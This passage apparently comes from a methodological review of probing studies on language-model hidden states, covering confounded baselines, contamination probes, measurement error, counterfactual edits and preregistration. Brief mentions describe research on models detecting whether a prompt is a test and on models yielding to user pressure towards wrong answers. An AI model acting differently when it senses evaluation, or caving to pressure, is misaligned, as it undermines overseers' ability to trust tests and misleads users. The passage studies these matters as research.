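Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the dataset indicators may remove real information about reasoning. They suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and response length. A probe would probably still do well after that, but vocabulary could explain its success. The design can't separate format from reasoning with either set of controls.

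### Evidence from the model's behaviour

Two further experiments did not depend on the regression. In one, Sahoo and colleagues used the model's last-layer hidden states to match each piece of its written reasoning to the most similar of three short descriptions, of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The match was the intended kind of reasoning in 42.5% of cases, which they interpreted as evidence that the model uses largely the same strategy for all three kinds.

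With several hundred pieces of reasoning, the standard error is less than 2 percentage points, so 42.5% is clearly above the 33.3% expected by chance. Sahoo and colleagues had written that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. By that criterion, the result counts weakly against their conclusion. It isn't good evidence for distinct strategies either, because the written reasoning probably repeats words from the problem, which can reveal the dataset.

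The other experiment tested whether the differences between the average hidden states affect the model's answers. Sahoo and colleagues took up to 15 problems the model had got wrong and shifted its hidden states along the direction from one kind of reasoning to another. The model answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

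With 15 problems, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is just over one problem, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. It also tests whether the model uses the direction rather than whether the hidden states encode the kind of reasoning. Neither experiment can replace a dataset in which format and reasoning vary separately.

### When more controls make a weaker baseline

A baseline can also fail because it has too many features. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies probes for benchmark contamination, where a model's training data include the questions later used to test it. The probe is meant to distinguish a suspect benchmark's questions from similar reference questions that were not in the training data. If it beats a baseline that uses only surface features, a researcher might conclude that training on the benchmark left a trace in the hidden states.

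Braun tested this reasoning on simulated hidden states with 12 layers of 96 numbers each. The 200 suspect questions differed from the 400 reference questions in a surface property but not in contamination. A test at the usual 5% level should therefore give a false positive in about 5% of simulations.

| Features in the baseline | Baseline's accuracy | False positives, best layer's margin | False positives, average margin |
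|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

The error rate rises because the larger baselines are less accurate, which makes the probe's margin larger. To see why extra features lower accuracy, suppose that two classes lie δ standard deviations apart along one of p features, and that the others are noise. A simple classifier weights each feature by the difference between its average values in the two classes. With n training examples per class, each weight has a random error with variance 2/n. Adding up p such errors gives an expected accuracy of about

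Φ( δ² / (2√(δ² + 2p/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 1 and n = 200, the accuracy is about 64% for 96 features, 59% for 400 and 56% for 1,200. These figures are close to Braun's. With unlimited training data, the accuracy would be 69% in all three cases, because the classes are equally far apart.

Comparing the margin with the margin on shuffled labels doesn't correct the problem. After shuffling, the probe and the baseline both score about 50%, so their typical difference is zero. With the real labels, both can pick up the surface difference between the two sets of questions, but the baseline with 1,200 features does so less accurately, so the margin is positive even without contamination.

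A cautious researcher could easily make this mistake by adding more controls. Braun's list of recommended surface features includes the frequencies of short character sequences, which can far outnumber the dimensions of a hidden state. Li and colleagues' check that a combined baseline is not much worse than any of its parts would help catch the problem.

### Comparing layers instead of subtracting a baseline

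Braun's remedy is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Let Aₗ be the probe's accuracy at layer l and A₀ the accuracy of the surface baseline. The researcher chooses weights wₗ that sum to zero and calculates

T = Σ wₗ(Aₗ − A₀) = Σ wₗAₗ

The baseline cancels out of the contrast because it is the same at every layer. Suppose the probe scores 65% at an early layer and 70% at a late one, and the contrast gives these layers weights of −1 and +1. The margins are 0 and 5 points against a baseline of 65%, and 8 and 13 points against a baseline of 57%. The contrast is 5 points in both cases. In the simulations, the contrast gave false positives at most 2.5% of the time for all three baseline sizes.

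With this contrast, a positive result means that the two sets of questions become easier to separate deeper in the network, not that the probe beats the surface features. Braun expected contamination to make the sets easier to separate in deeper layers, since the embedding layer can reflect only surface differences.

But surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect with depth. When Braun made the surface signal grow by 50% across the layers, the contrast gave false positives 71.7% of the time. In a second simulator, noise built up from layer to layer, and the probe's accuracy without contamination fell from 75.4% to 65.7%. The contrast was then negative even without contamination, and the test could no longer detect contamination.

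To correct for this, Braun estimated how accuracy normally changes with depth by comparing two groups of reference questions. Neither group was in the training data, so any such change must come from surface differences. Subtracting this "placebo" pattern reduced the false positive rate from 71.7% to 5.0%.

The placebo comparison needs as many questions as the main one, because a probe's accuracy depends on how much training data it has. In one simulator, the false positive rate was 21.7% with half as many questions and 6.7% with equal numbers. The two groups must also differ in the right surface feature. In the simulations, a poorly chosen feature did not cause more false positives, but it reduced the chance of detecting real contamination from 82.5% to 45.0%.

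### Counting the baseline's own error

The placebo correction worked in simulations but caused a new problem on real models. Braun used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated by adding randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. A baseline using surface features could barely distinguish the included questions from the omitted ones, with an accuracy of 50.8% to 51.5%, as expected from a random split.

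Braun first calculated p-values by shuffling the labels while keeping the placebo correction fixed. But the correction is an estimate that depends on which reference questions happen to go into each group. Braun therefore repeated the grouping with eight random seeds and added the resulting variance to the test.

| Copies in the training data | Text given to the model | Corrected contrast | p, correction treated as exact | p, with its variance included |
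|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

For the third row, the correction's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled-label results. If the two errors are independent, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times what the original test assumed. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745.

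The new p-value is uncertain. A standard deviation estimated from eight seeds is typically off by about a quarter, so the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.10. Braun reports no verdict for this case, and the other results support that decision. Fifty copies of the questions gave a weaker signal than seven, although more repetition should make contamination easier to detect. With seven copies, the result changed sign when the model was given only the question. The contrast was not significant before the placebo correction, so the apparent detection came from the correction.

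This problem did not appear in the simulations because their placebo groups were based on a variable closely tied to the true surface difference. With real text, the researcher has to guess which feature matters, and a poor guess makes the grouping nearly arbitrary. When Braun simulated poorer guesses, the correction's standard deviation rose about twentyfold.

When researchers compare a probe with any fitted baseline, a confidence interval that treats the baseline as an exact number will be too narrow. Resampling the test questions isn't enough if the probe and the baseline stay fixed, because both would have come out differently with other training data. In Braun's simulations, resampling with a fixed probe had a false positive rate of up to 8.7%, compared with at most 2.5% for a test that refitted the probe each time.

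### Nuisance variables measured with error

Even a baseline estimated from unlimited data can leave a false signal if it measures the nuisance variable badly. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrated this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were a noisy measure of temperature. Controlling for the ratings left a false link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

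The same thing can happen in a probing study when a researcher uses prompt length to control for difficulty. Let d be a question's true difficulty, with variance 1. Suppose the target is y = d + e₁, the probe's score is s = d + e₂ and the researcher's measure of difficulty is b = d + e₃, where the errors are independent and e₁ and e₂ have variance 1. The probe's score is then correlated with the target only because both depend on difficulty.

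Let α be the measure's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true difficulty. Controlling for b leaves a covariance of 1 − α between the target and the probe's score, and each of them keeps a variance of 2 − α. Their partial correlation is therefore

(1 − α) / (2 − α)

The false remainder is 0.5 when the measure is useless, 0.375 when its reliability is 0.4, and 0.167 when its reliability is 0.8. It reaches zero only when the measure is perfect. Some of what Di Cicco's probe kept after prompt length was removed could be a false remainder of this kind.

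More data make the false conclusion more likely. A correlation of 0.167 is less than two standard errors from zero with 100 questions, so a researcher might dismiss it, but it is more than five with 1,000 questions. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false positive rates for several typical studies. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the rate was 9% for 300 people and correlations of 0.4, and 25% for 30,000 people, even though the correlations were only 0.2.

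A researcher who knows the reliability of b can correct for it. In the example with α = 0.8, the variance of b is 1.25, of which 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 reflects true difficulty. Using 1 instead of 1.25 in the regression formula removes all of the false covariance. If the researcher assumes a reliability of 0.9 instead, a covariance of 0.11 remains. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate reliability from several measures of the same variable. When only one measure is available, they advise repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities.

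### Breaking the correlation in the data

A better remedy is to collect data in which the nuisance variable doesn't predict the target. For example, each reasoning dataset could include all three kinds of reasoning in the same format. Ben-Ami and colleagues' crossed video design does this, and *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) assigns the nuisance at random, independently of the target.

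Removing a nuisance that is only partly correlated with the target still removes some of the target's variance. If their correlation is ρ, a fraction 1 − ρ² remains. At ρ = 0.9 this is 19%, so 750 examples provide about as much information on the target's separate effect as 143 would if the two were uncorrelated. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, ρ = 1, so none of the variance remains.

Braun found that membership in the training data overlaps almost completely with date in WikiMIA, a popular dataset for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. A classifier that never used the model separated the dataset's two groups of texts with about 86% accuracy. The probe's contrast was positive, but Braun refused to interpret it because either the difference in dates or real memorization could have produced it. The random split of PIQA doesn't have this problem.

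Crossing the variables can change a study's conclusion in either direction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crossed them and found that ordinary probes mainly tracked format. But according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the same study also found that probes trained on pairs with no correlation between format and context could detect whether a prompt was a test, a signal that was missed with the ordinary training data.

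However, crossing two variables doesn't remove other differences. In the evaluation-awareness data, the casual test prompts came from MuTual, a dialogue dataset, while the casual user prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A probe could therefore tell the two kinds of casual prompt apart by differences between these sources.

### Editing only the nuisance

A researcher can also change the nuisance in an existing text, keep the target the same and see whether the probe's score changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used such edits to compare equally accurate probes. Suppose one probe's score equals the target T, which is 0 or 1, and another's equals T + 0.5N, where the nuisance N is also 0 or 1. The second probe gives negative examples 0 or 0.5 and positive examples 1 or 1.5. Both probes rank every positive above every negative, so both have an AUROC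 of 1, but only the second probe's score changes when the nuisance is edited.

Klein tested probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. One probe classified sentiment about a restaurant's service, with sentiment about the food as the nuisance. Another distinguished surgeons from nurses in biographies, with gender as the nuisance. The other two detected negative product reviews, with negation as the nuisance in one and first-person wording in the other.

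Human writers made the restaurant edits, and a language model made the rest, for example by changing the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language-model judges, one of them the model that had written the edits, checked that the target had stayed the same. Klein kept only the edits that both judges accepted, which ranged from 41% of the restaurant edits to 93% of the biography edits. As a control, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which barely changed the scores.

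The main measure is the average change in the score after a nuisance edit, divided by the average difference in score between the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edit didn't shift the score on average, and 1 means it shifted the score as much as changing the target would. The table includes only probes that were trained on data in which the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time and whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within 0.01.

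| Target and nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Service and food sentiment | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review and negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review and first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Some probes were several times as sensitive to the nuisance as others that were equally accurate. In the restaurant reviews, changing only the opinion about the food could move the "service" score 83% of the way to the opposite class. Accuracy was also a poor guide to which probe to choose, because its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

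The probes' training data caused most of this sensitivity. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, but probes relied on it when Klein selected training data in which it matched the target 90% of the time. When the nuisance matched the target only half the time, which removes the correlation, the average shifts for the most accurate probes were within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where they still reached 0.28 for Qwen.

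Klein also removed the nuisance from the hidden states by erasing the difference between its two groups within each target class. For occupation and gender in Qwen, this reduced the shift from 0.22 to 0.07 with almost no loss of accuracy. The method works because each occupation includes both men and women. It would be impossible with Sahoo and colleagues' data, where each kind of reasoning comes from a single dataset. Klein didn't judge the probes by how much linear information remained after erasure, because equalizing the class means largely determines that result in advance.

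If no edits are available, a researcher can test the probe on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. Choosing among probes, including the erased version, by their AUROC on such examples reduced the restaurant shift for Qwen from 0.69 to 0.34 and lowered ordinary AUROC by 0.007.

It is difficult to edit one property of a text without affecting another. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged that 12% to 22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. Editing also tests only the nuisances that the researcher thinks of, and it shows what affects the probe's score rather than what the model uses.

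A correction fitted to one type of edit may not work on others. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* fitted a correction for the effect of code formatting on one edit template and applied it to three more. On one of them, the formatting effect shrank from −1.150 to −0.185, but on another it grew from −0.340 to −0.695. Fitting the correction on all the other templates still left an effect of −0.574 on the template where it had grown. Researchers therefore need to test a correction on types of edit that they didn't use to fit it.

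## Declaring controls before seeing the results

Most of the baselines described so far are reasonable for some claim, so a researcher who has already seen the scores can pick the one that makes the probe look best and still describe the comparison accurately. Predeclaration limits this freedom by fixing the baselines, the statistic and the decision rule in a dated record before the results exist, though the declared baselines may still be poor.

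### How much a late choice adds

Suppose a probe is exactly as good as each of four baselines, and its measured margins over them have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of four independent standard normal values averages 1.03, so a researcher who reports only the most favourable comparison will report a lead of 1.03 × 2 ≈ 2.1 points on average. If the researcher tests each margin at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

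The bias reverses if a researcher always reports the strongest of the four baselines, as Kazei did. An equally good probe then appears 2.1 points worse on average. This rule makes false findings rare but can hide a small real lead.

In practice the margins are correlated, because they are all calculated from the same probe score. With a correlation of ρ, the expected best margin is 2.1 × √(1 − ρ). If the probe and the baselines are equally noisy and their errors are independent, ρ is 0.5. It is higher when the baselines share features, for example when one uses word counts and another uses word counts plus length.

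| Correlation between margins | Expected best margin | Chance of a false finding (one-sided tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 points | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 points | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

Choosing the layer by its test score further inflates the probe's lead. Suppose the probe and each baseline contribute equally to the variance of the margin between them, and the researcher tries ten layers with independent errors. Choosing the best layer then adds 2.2 points on average and choosing the most favourable baseline adds 1.5, so the probe has an expected lead of 3.6 points even if it has no real advantage. The real figure is usually lower because neighbouring layers hold similar states. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, choosing the best layer adds only 0.7 points, close to the 0.6 that Kazei measured with shuffled labels. Choosing the layer using only the training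 data removes this part of the bias.

These calculations cover only noise, which shrinks as the test set grows. Baselines usually also differ in true strength, and more data doesn't remove that difference. The tool-call probe described earlier scored 0.369 above guessing and 0.039 above a decoder that used surface features. Reporting only the larger margin would not be a statistical error, since the probe does beat guessing, but it would be a mistake to treat that margin as evidence against every other explanation.

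### Evidence from psychology

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured how flexible analysis affects the false-positive rate by simulating 15,000 experiments with no real effect and 20 participants in each of two groups. Trying the analysis with and without gender as a control variable, or with an interaction between gender and the treatment, produced a significant effect in 11.7% of the experiments. Choosing between two correlated outcome measures and their average produced one in 9.5%. Combining both kinds of choice with a flexible sample size and the option of dropping a condition raised the rate to 60.7%.

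They also ran a real experiment to show how absurd the results can be. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. They adjusted for the students' fathers' ages and found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who had heard the control song (p = 0.040).

Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors who control for a variable should also report the result without that control. In a probing study, this means reporting the probe's original score next to its score after residualization, as Di Cicco did with 0.881 and 0.842.

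Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that choosing the details of an analysis based on the data inflates the error rate, even if the researcher runs only one analysis. Suppose a researcher notices that the prompts in one class are longer and adds length as the baseline. If the classes had differed in vocabulary instead, the same researcher would have used word counts. The researcher runs only one test, but its error rate depends on all the tests they would have run on different data.

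### Correcting for the search

A researcher who has tried many analyses can correct for the search afterwards. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of analyses. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, considered 48 ways to test whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications. Bonferroni would require a p-value below about 0.001 from one of them, which is too strict when many of the analyses are near copies of each other. The minP method takes the overlap into account:

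1. Run every analysis and record the smallest p-value.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, rerun every analysis and record the smallest p-value again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Report the share of shuffled datasets whose smallest p-value is no larger than the original one.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. The study had also tested many other foods. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, a p-value that small turned up about 28% of the time.

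Fully shuffling the labels is a problem when applying minP to a probe's margins, because it also puts the baselines at chance, as happened in Braun's simulations. Shuffling them only within groups that share a value of the nuisance variable is closer to what the researcher needs.

Even a correct minP test would show only that the probe beats at least one baseline, while most claims about encoding require it to beat all of them. For that stronger claim, the researcher can test each margin at the 5% level and require every test to pass. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because if the claim is false, at least one baseline is at least as good as the probe, and the test against that baseline passes at most 5% of the time.

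### What a declaration has to fix

A statement such as "we will control for prompt length" leaves most of the decisions open. A useful declaration settles at least seven.

| Decision | What the researcher writes down | What could otherwise change later |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The labelling rule and the examples to exclude | Whether refusals count as errors |
| Layer | One layer, or a rule that uses only training data | The layer with the best test score |
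| Baselines | Features, classifier, tuning and training data for each | A baseline with less tuning than the probe |
| Comparison | Score difference, conditional gain or residualization, and the measure | Whichever has the preferred sign |
| Several baselines | Whether the probe must beat all of them | The choice of the weakest |
| Smallest margin that counts | A number to compare with the whole interval | Any positive margin becomes a finding |
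| No verdict | Results that would decide nothing | A broken test becomes evidence of absence |

Several of these decisions affected the results of studies covered earlier. For example, the choice between score difference and conditional gain affected Li and colleagues' results, and the choice of classifier for the text baseline affected Subhnil and colleagues' results.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, shows how a verdict rule can work. The study measures how much a small region of a language model's hidden-state space twists, a quantity called holonomy. Richards predicted more twisting along directions that a sparse autoencoder had marked as active than along control directions, and fixed four possible verdicts:

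- corroborated, if the whole confidence interval lies above a declared threshold;
- falsified, if the whole interval lies below it;
- inconclusive, if the interval includes the threshold;
- undefined, if the data do not allow the comparison.

The active directions had less twisting than the controls, with a difference of −0.294 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval −0.440 to −0.149), which falsified the prediction. Richards also predicted the order of three types of direction, to be compared at equal magnitude. Their magnitudes did not overlap enough for this comparison, so the verdict was "undefined". Without the option of an "undefined" verdict, Richards might have compared the types at unequal magnitudes and reported an order that came from magnitude alone.

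The entropy comparison in *Confidence Without Cause* would have counted as "inconclusive" under the same rule with a declared minimum lead of 0.03 in AUROC.

A minimum margin also affects how much data the study needs. If the margin is 0.03 and the interval extends 0.02 on either side of the estimate, the estimate must exceed 0.05 for the whole interval to lie above the margin. A probe with a true lead of 0.05 would then pass only half the time. The researcher should calculate the required sample size before collecting the data, because a study that is too small will mostly produce inconclusive results.

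### A study that labels every analysis

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asks whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write down, such as a + b on the way to a + b − c. The main baseline is a probe that is given only the input digits. In an appendix, Merin labels the analyses as pre-registered, post hoc, exploratory or pilot, and notes which post hoc analyses had a rule written down before they were run.

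| Analysis | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value at the last prompt token | Pre-registered | Unscorable |
| First study of a + b | Pre-registered | Unclear: 0.118, with 0.15 required |
| Second study of a + b | Pre-registered, but with a new bar set after the first | Passed 0.025 on word problems, failed on bare addition |
| Original test of the operation | Pre-registered | Failed its positive control |
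| Replacement test of the operation | Pre-registered on new controls | Passed on two models, unscorable on a third |

Marking the result in the first row as unscorable prevented a mistake. As a check, the probe also had to read a digit that appeared in the question. It scored 40.8%, the same as always guessing the most common digit. A probe that fails this check can't show that an intermediate value is missing. Merin then compared sets of prompts that differed only in one digit, which removes everything else the prompts have in common. A probe on these differences read the digit with 92–97% accuracy in the same model, so the digit was already present when the first probe failed to read it.

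The second study is weaker evidence than readers might expect from a pre-registered study, because Shalev Merin cut the required margin to a sixth of its original size after a result fell just short of it. The two studies also used different controls and scoring. With the new controls but the first study's scoring, the second study's margin was 0.052, about a third of the original requirement. Readers can discount the result for this only because Merin reports when the required margin changed.

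The last two rows concern a test of whether the hidden state tracks a + b when the problem adds and a − b when it subtracts. The original test compared probe accuracies. It failed on a case where the model was about to write the value, because probes there could read almost any function of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy, which left no room for a difference. Merin's replacement compares shares of variance. To set its pass mark, Merin simulated 420 datasets that contained no such value, took the largest result (0.19), multiplied it by 1.5 and rounded up to 0.30.

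The replacement test then passed on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and none of 420 new simulated datasets produced a false positive. Merin chose Mistral after seeing the other results, to replace a smaller Qwen model that had solved only 78% of the problems, below the required 80%. The test was already fixed by then, so the substitution is less worrying than a change of statistic would have been.

### Predictions that failed

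A declaration is most useful when the result disappoints the researcher. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied how language models respond when a user pushes them towards a wrong answer, and fixed two hypotheses before generating any data. The first was that a probe would predict the correctness of the model's next answer better than the model's stated confidence did. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and it missed both declared thresholds. The second was that pressure would raise the model's stated confidence but not the probe's predicted probability of a correct answer. Stated confidence instead fell by 0.17. *Not One Belief* reports both failures and labels nearly all its other results exploratory.

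Another pair of failed predictions concerned what small transformers encode. The researcher proposed that hidden states hold a property only if the model needs it to predict the next token, and committed the predictions to a public code repository before training the models. For a model trained on paths through 8 × 8 mazes, the theory implied that the hidden states should not encode the starting cell, since the next step depends only on the current cell and the goal. The researcher declared that the probe should beat the baseline, an untrained network, by no more than 0.10.

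The probe identified the starting cell with 0.20 accuracy on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a lead of 0.15. Without the declared limit, the researcher could easily have called 0.20 a low score and the theory a success, even though guessing among 64 cells gives less than 0.02. The researcher then weakened the theory and tested it on web-server logs, where it implied that a running count of large responses should be absent. The probe's lead there was 0.29, so the revised theory also failed.

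Researchers can also declare how confident they are in each prediction, which lets readers check the researchers' judgement as well as their theory. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merged neural networks fail, fixed 14 predictions in advance, each with a stated confidence level. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

### A program that refuses a dataset

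A researcher can also write a control into the software that builds the data. Before Ben-Ami and colleagues ran any video model, their program computed how well each nuisance variable visible in the input, such as elapsed time, predicted the label. If any variable's AUROC differed from 0.5 by more than 0.10, the program did not create the dataset. The limit applies on both sides of 0.5 because an AUROC of 0.428 is as informative about the label as one of 0.572.

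When a variable failed, the researchers had to change how they sampled the examples rather than relax the threshold. When they took not-ready windows only from before the evidence, elapsed time had an AUROC of 0.950, far outside the limit. Taking them from both before and after the evidence lowered it to 0.527, well inside the limit. For the crossed design, in which every window appears once as ready and once as not ready, the threshold was 20 times stricter, and the largest deviation was exactly zero.

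Some variables inevitably predict the label, as elapsed time does when a model sees a video from the beginning. The researcher can exempt such a variable by name, and the program records the exemption in its output. The other variables stay under the normal limit.

Unlike a written promise, this audit takes effect before the researcher has a probe score to protect. But it tests only one variable at a time, so ten independent, normally distributed variables with an AUROC of 0.58 each would all pass, even though together they could predict the label with an AUROC of about 0.74. It also misses patterns that aren't simply increasing or decreasing, such as when a variable's values for ready windows fall between those for two groups of not-ready windows. Fitting a flexible classifier to all the nuisance variables at once and applying the same threshold to its held-out score would fix both problems.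 The audit still couldn't test variables that the researcher didn't record.

### What a timestamp can prove

Probing experiments often take only minutes, so a decision rule recorded before the official run may still have been written after an earlier one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) lists when its decision rules entered the code repository and when the first results appeared. For the text and metadata baselines on one question, the times were 09:33 and 09:34 on 25 September. For another set of text baselines, both happened within the same minute. A plausible reason for the short gaps is that the code was ready and only the rule remained to be written. The paper concludes that the record "establishes order, not independence".

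The researchers fixed the text baselines more than two months after the test of the study's main question produced its first results on 11 July. They may therefore have already known a good deal about the hidden states, which is another reason for caution about those baselines.

The word "preregistered" also covers records of very different strength. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), it refers to local documents with a date or a hash, not entries in a public registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Publishing it proves that the file existed in that form, but a researcher could hash several contradictory declarations and later reveal only the one that came true. A registry where outsiders can see every entry makes this harder. Merin committed the declarations to a private repository and later published the commit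 history, but could not recover when five of the studies were first run.

Researchers can avoid this problem by declaring the test before the model exists. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe a study in which Thomas and colleagues tested their predictions on the first eligible model released after the plan, so nobody could have run the test before planning it. Xu and Chen acknowledge that this is a stronger standard than their own.

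Pilot studies raise a similar problem even when the researcher discloses them. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* froze its numerical predictions after two pilot conditions, but before a sweep of 1,296. If a pilot uses the same examples as the final study, trying four baselines and declaring the worst-performing one still produces the full 2.1-point bias calculated earlier. New examples remove the part of that bias that comes from noise, but the researcher still benefits from having found a baseline that really is weak.

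*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried during development and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. A version for probing studies should cover baselines and layers in the same way.

### Bad baselines and missing controls

A baseline declared in advance can still be weak. Xu and Chen tested automatic searches for better prompts and settings around a fixed language model. In their second study, the declared baseline was the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which answered 20.3% of the questions correctly. Two versions found by the search reached 54.0% and 54.5%, about 34 points above that baseline but less than one point above the 53.9% that always giving the same answer would have scored.

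The declared comparison was therefore a clear success, although the search had found almost nothing better than a constant answer. Xu and Chen reported the constant answer as a descriptive result alongside that comparison, then made it a declared baseline in their third study. In that study, the search beat the constant answer on one task, sentiment in financial news. Declaring the baseline in a new study is a sensible way to use a control discovered late, because nobody has seen the new results yet.

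A measurement declared in advance can still be faulty. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models should handle documents that conflict with what they have learned, recorded hashes of its system, baselines, data and scoring program before each test. The scoring rule turned out to accept answers too easily. Under it, the system trailed its baseline by 1.2 points on one dataset and led by 6.8 on another. The paper reports both numbers but uses neither as evidence, so readers can see that it discarded a favourable result as well as an unfavourable one.

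Sometimes the need for a control becomes obvious only after the researcher sees the data. In the web-server experiment, the running count of large responses grows with position in the session, and trained networks represent position more sharply than untrained ones do. The researcher therefore added an undeclared control for position, and the probe's lead fell from 0.29 to 0.22. Both values are above the limit of 0.10, so the prediction failed with or without the control. Had the researcher followed the declaration exactly, an obvious alternative explanation would have gone untested.

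A control added late deserves suspicion when it favors the result the researcher hopes to find. A researcher who claims that a model encodes something has little to gain from an extra baseline that shrinks the margin. But one who wants to show that probes detect only superficial features could keep adding controls until the margin disappears. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, regressing out the name of the dataset was enough to guarantee that it would. In either case, readers need to see the result with the declared controls alongside the result with the added one.

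### Preregistration in language-technology research

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, brought the debate to natural language processing (NLP), the field in which many probing methods began. Preregistration was increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rarely discussed in NLP, so they drafted questions for researchers to answer before different kinds of study. They also argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the results exist. For probing this is probably the more valuable proposal, because a reviewer can object to a weak baseline while there is still time to replace it, whereas a timestamp only preserves it.

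Some evidence from other fields suggests that the practice works. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered work reported smaller effects and more null results than other work. Preregistration may have caused this difference by reducing selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also, for example, be more careful or ask riskier questions.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) considers whether NLP should require preregistration, drawing on a similar debate in epidemiology, another field that mostly analyses data rather than running clinical trials. A clinical trial creates new data after registration, but a probing study often uses a public dataset and a public model. Other researchers may already have published results on both, and a registration timestamp can't show that the researcher knew nothing about them.

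It is also hard to specify a plan in enough detail. Mandl and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether even the analysis plans of clinical trials are specific enough to prevent selective reporting, and that fixing a plan is harder for exploratory questions and complex data. Much probing work is exploratory, and a researcher who doesn't yet know which layer or property matters can't write a meaningful decision rule. Requiring one would lead to vague declarations or routine deviations from the plan.

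These objections are stronger against requiring every study to declare its controls in advance than against the practice itself. A researcher can explore freely with one model and set of prompts, then declare a single comparison and run it on new ones. This takes little work compared with a clinical trial, since a declaration for a probing study can fit on a page and new prompts are often easy to produce.

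### Reporting every reasonable baseline

The main alternative to choosing one comparison in advance is multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis and reports how the result varies. A study with five baselines, three ways of comparing them with the probe, three rules for choosing the layer and two performance measures has 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 versions.

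Vaccaro's simulation tests whether language models have an anchoring bias, meaning that an irrelevant number pulls their estimates towards it. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the test, varying the model, the prompt, the question, the treatment of outliers and other factors. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could select three models that all show the bias and present them as a robustness check, and readers could not tell how many other combinations gave different results.

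A multiverse analysis prevents researchers from hiding an unfavourable baseline, and readers don't have to trust a preregistration timestamp. Mandl and colleagues warn that it can leave the reader with conflicting results and no clear conclusion. In probing, much of that conflict is informative because the baselines test different explanations. For example, if a probe beats a prompt-length baseline but loses to a second language model, the two results are compatible findings about what the text contains.

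The share of baselines that a probe beats is a poor summary of its results because adding weak baselines raises it. A probe that beats four weak baselines and loses to a strong one has beaten 80% of them, and adding five more weak baselines raises that to 90%. The smallest margin and the baseline that produced it are more informative, provided that the baseline doesn't simply contain the label.

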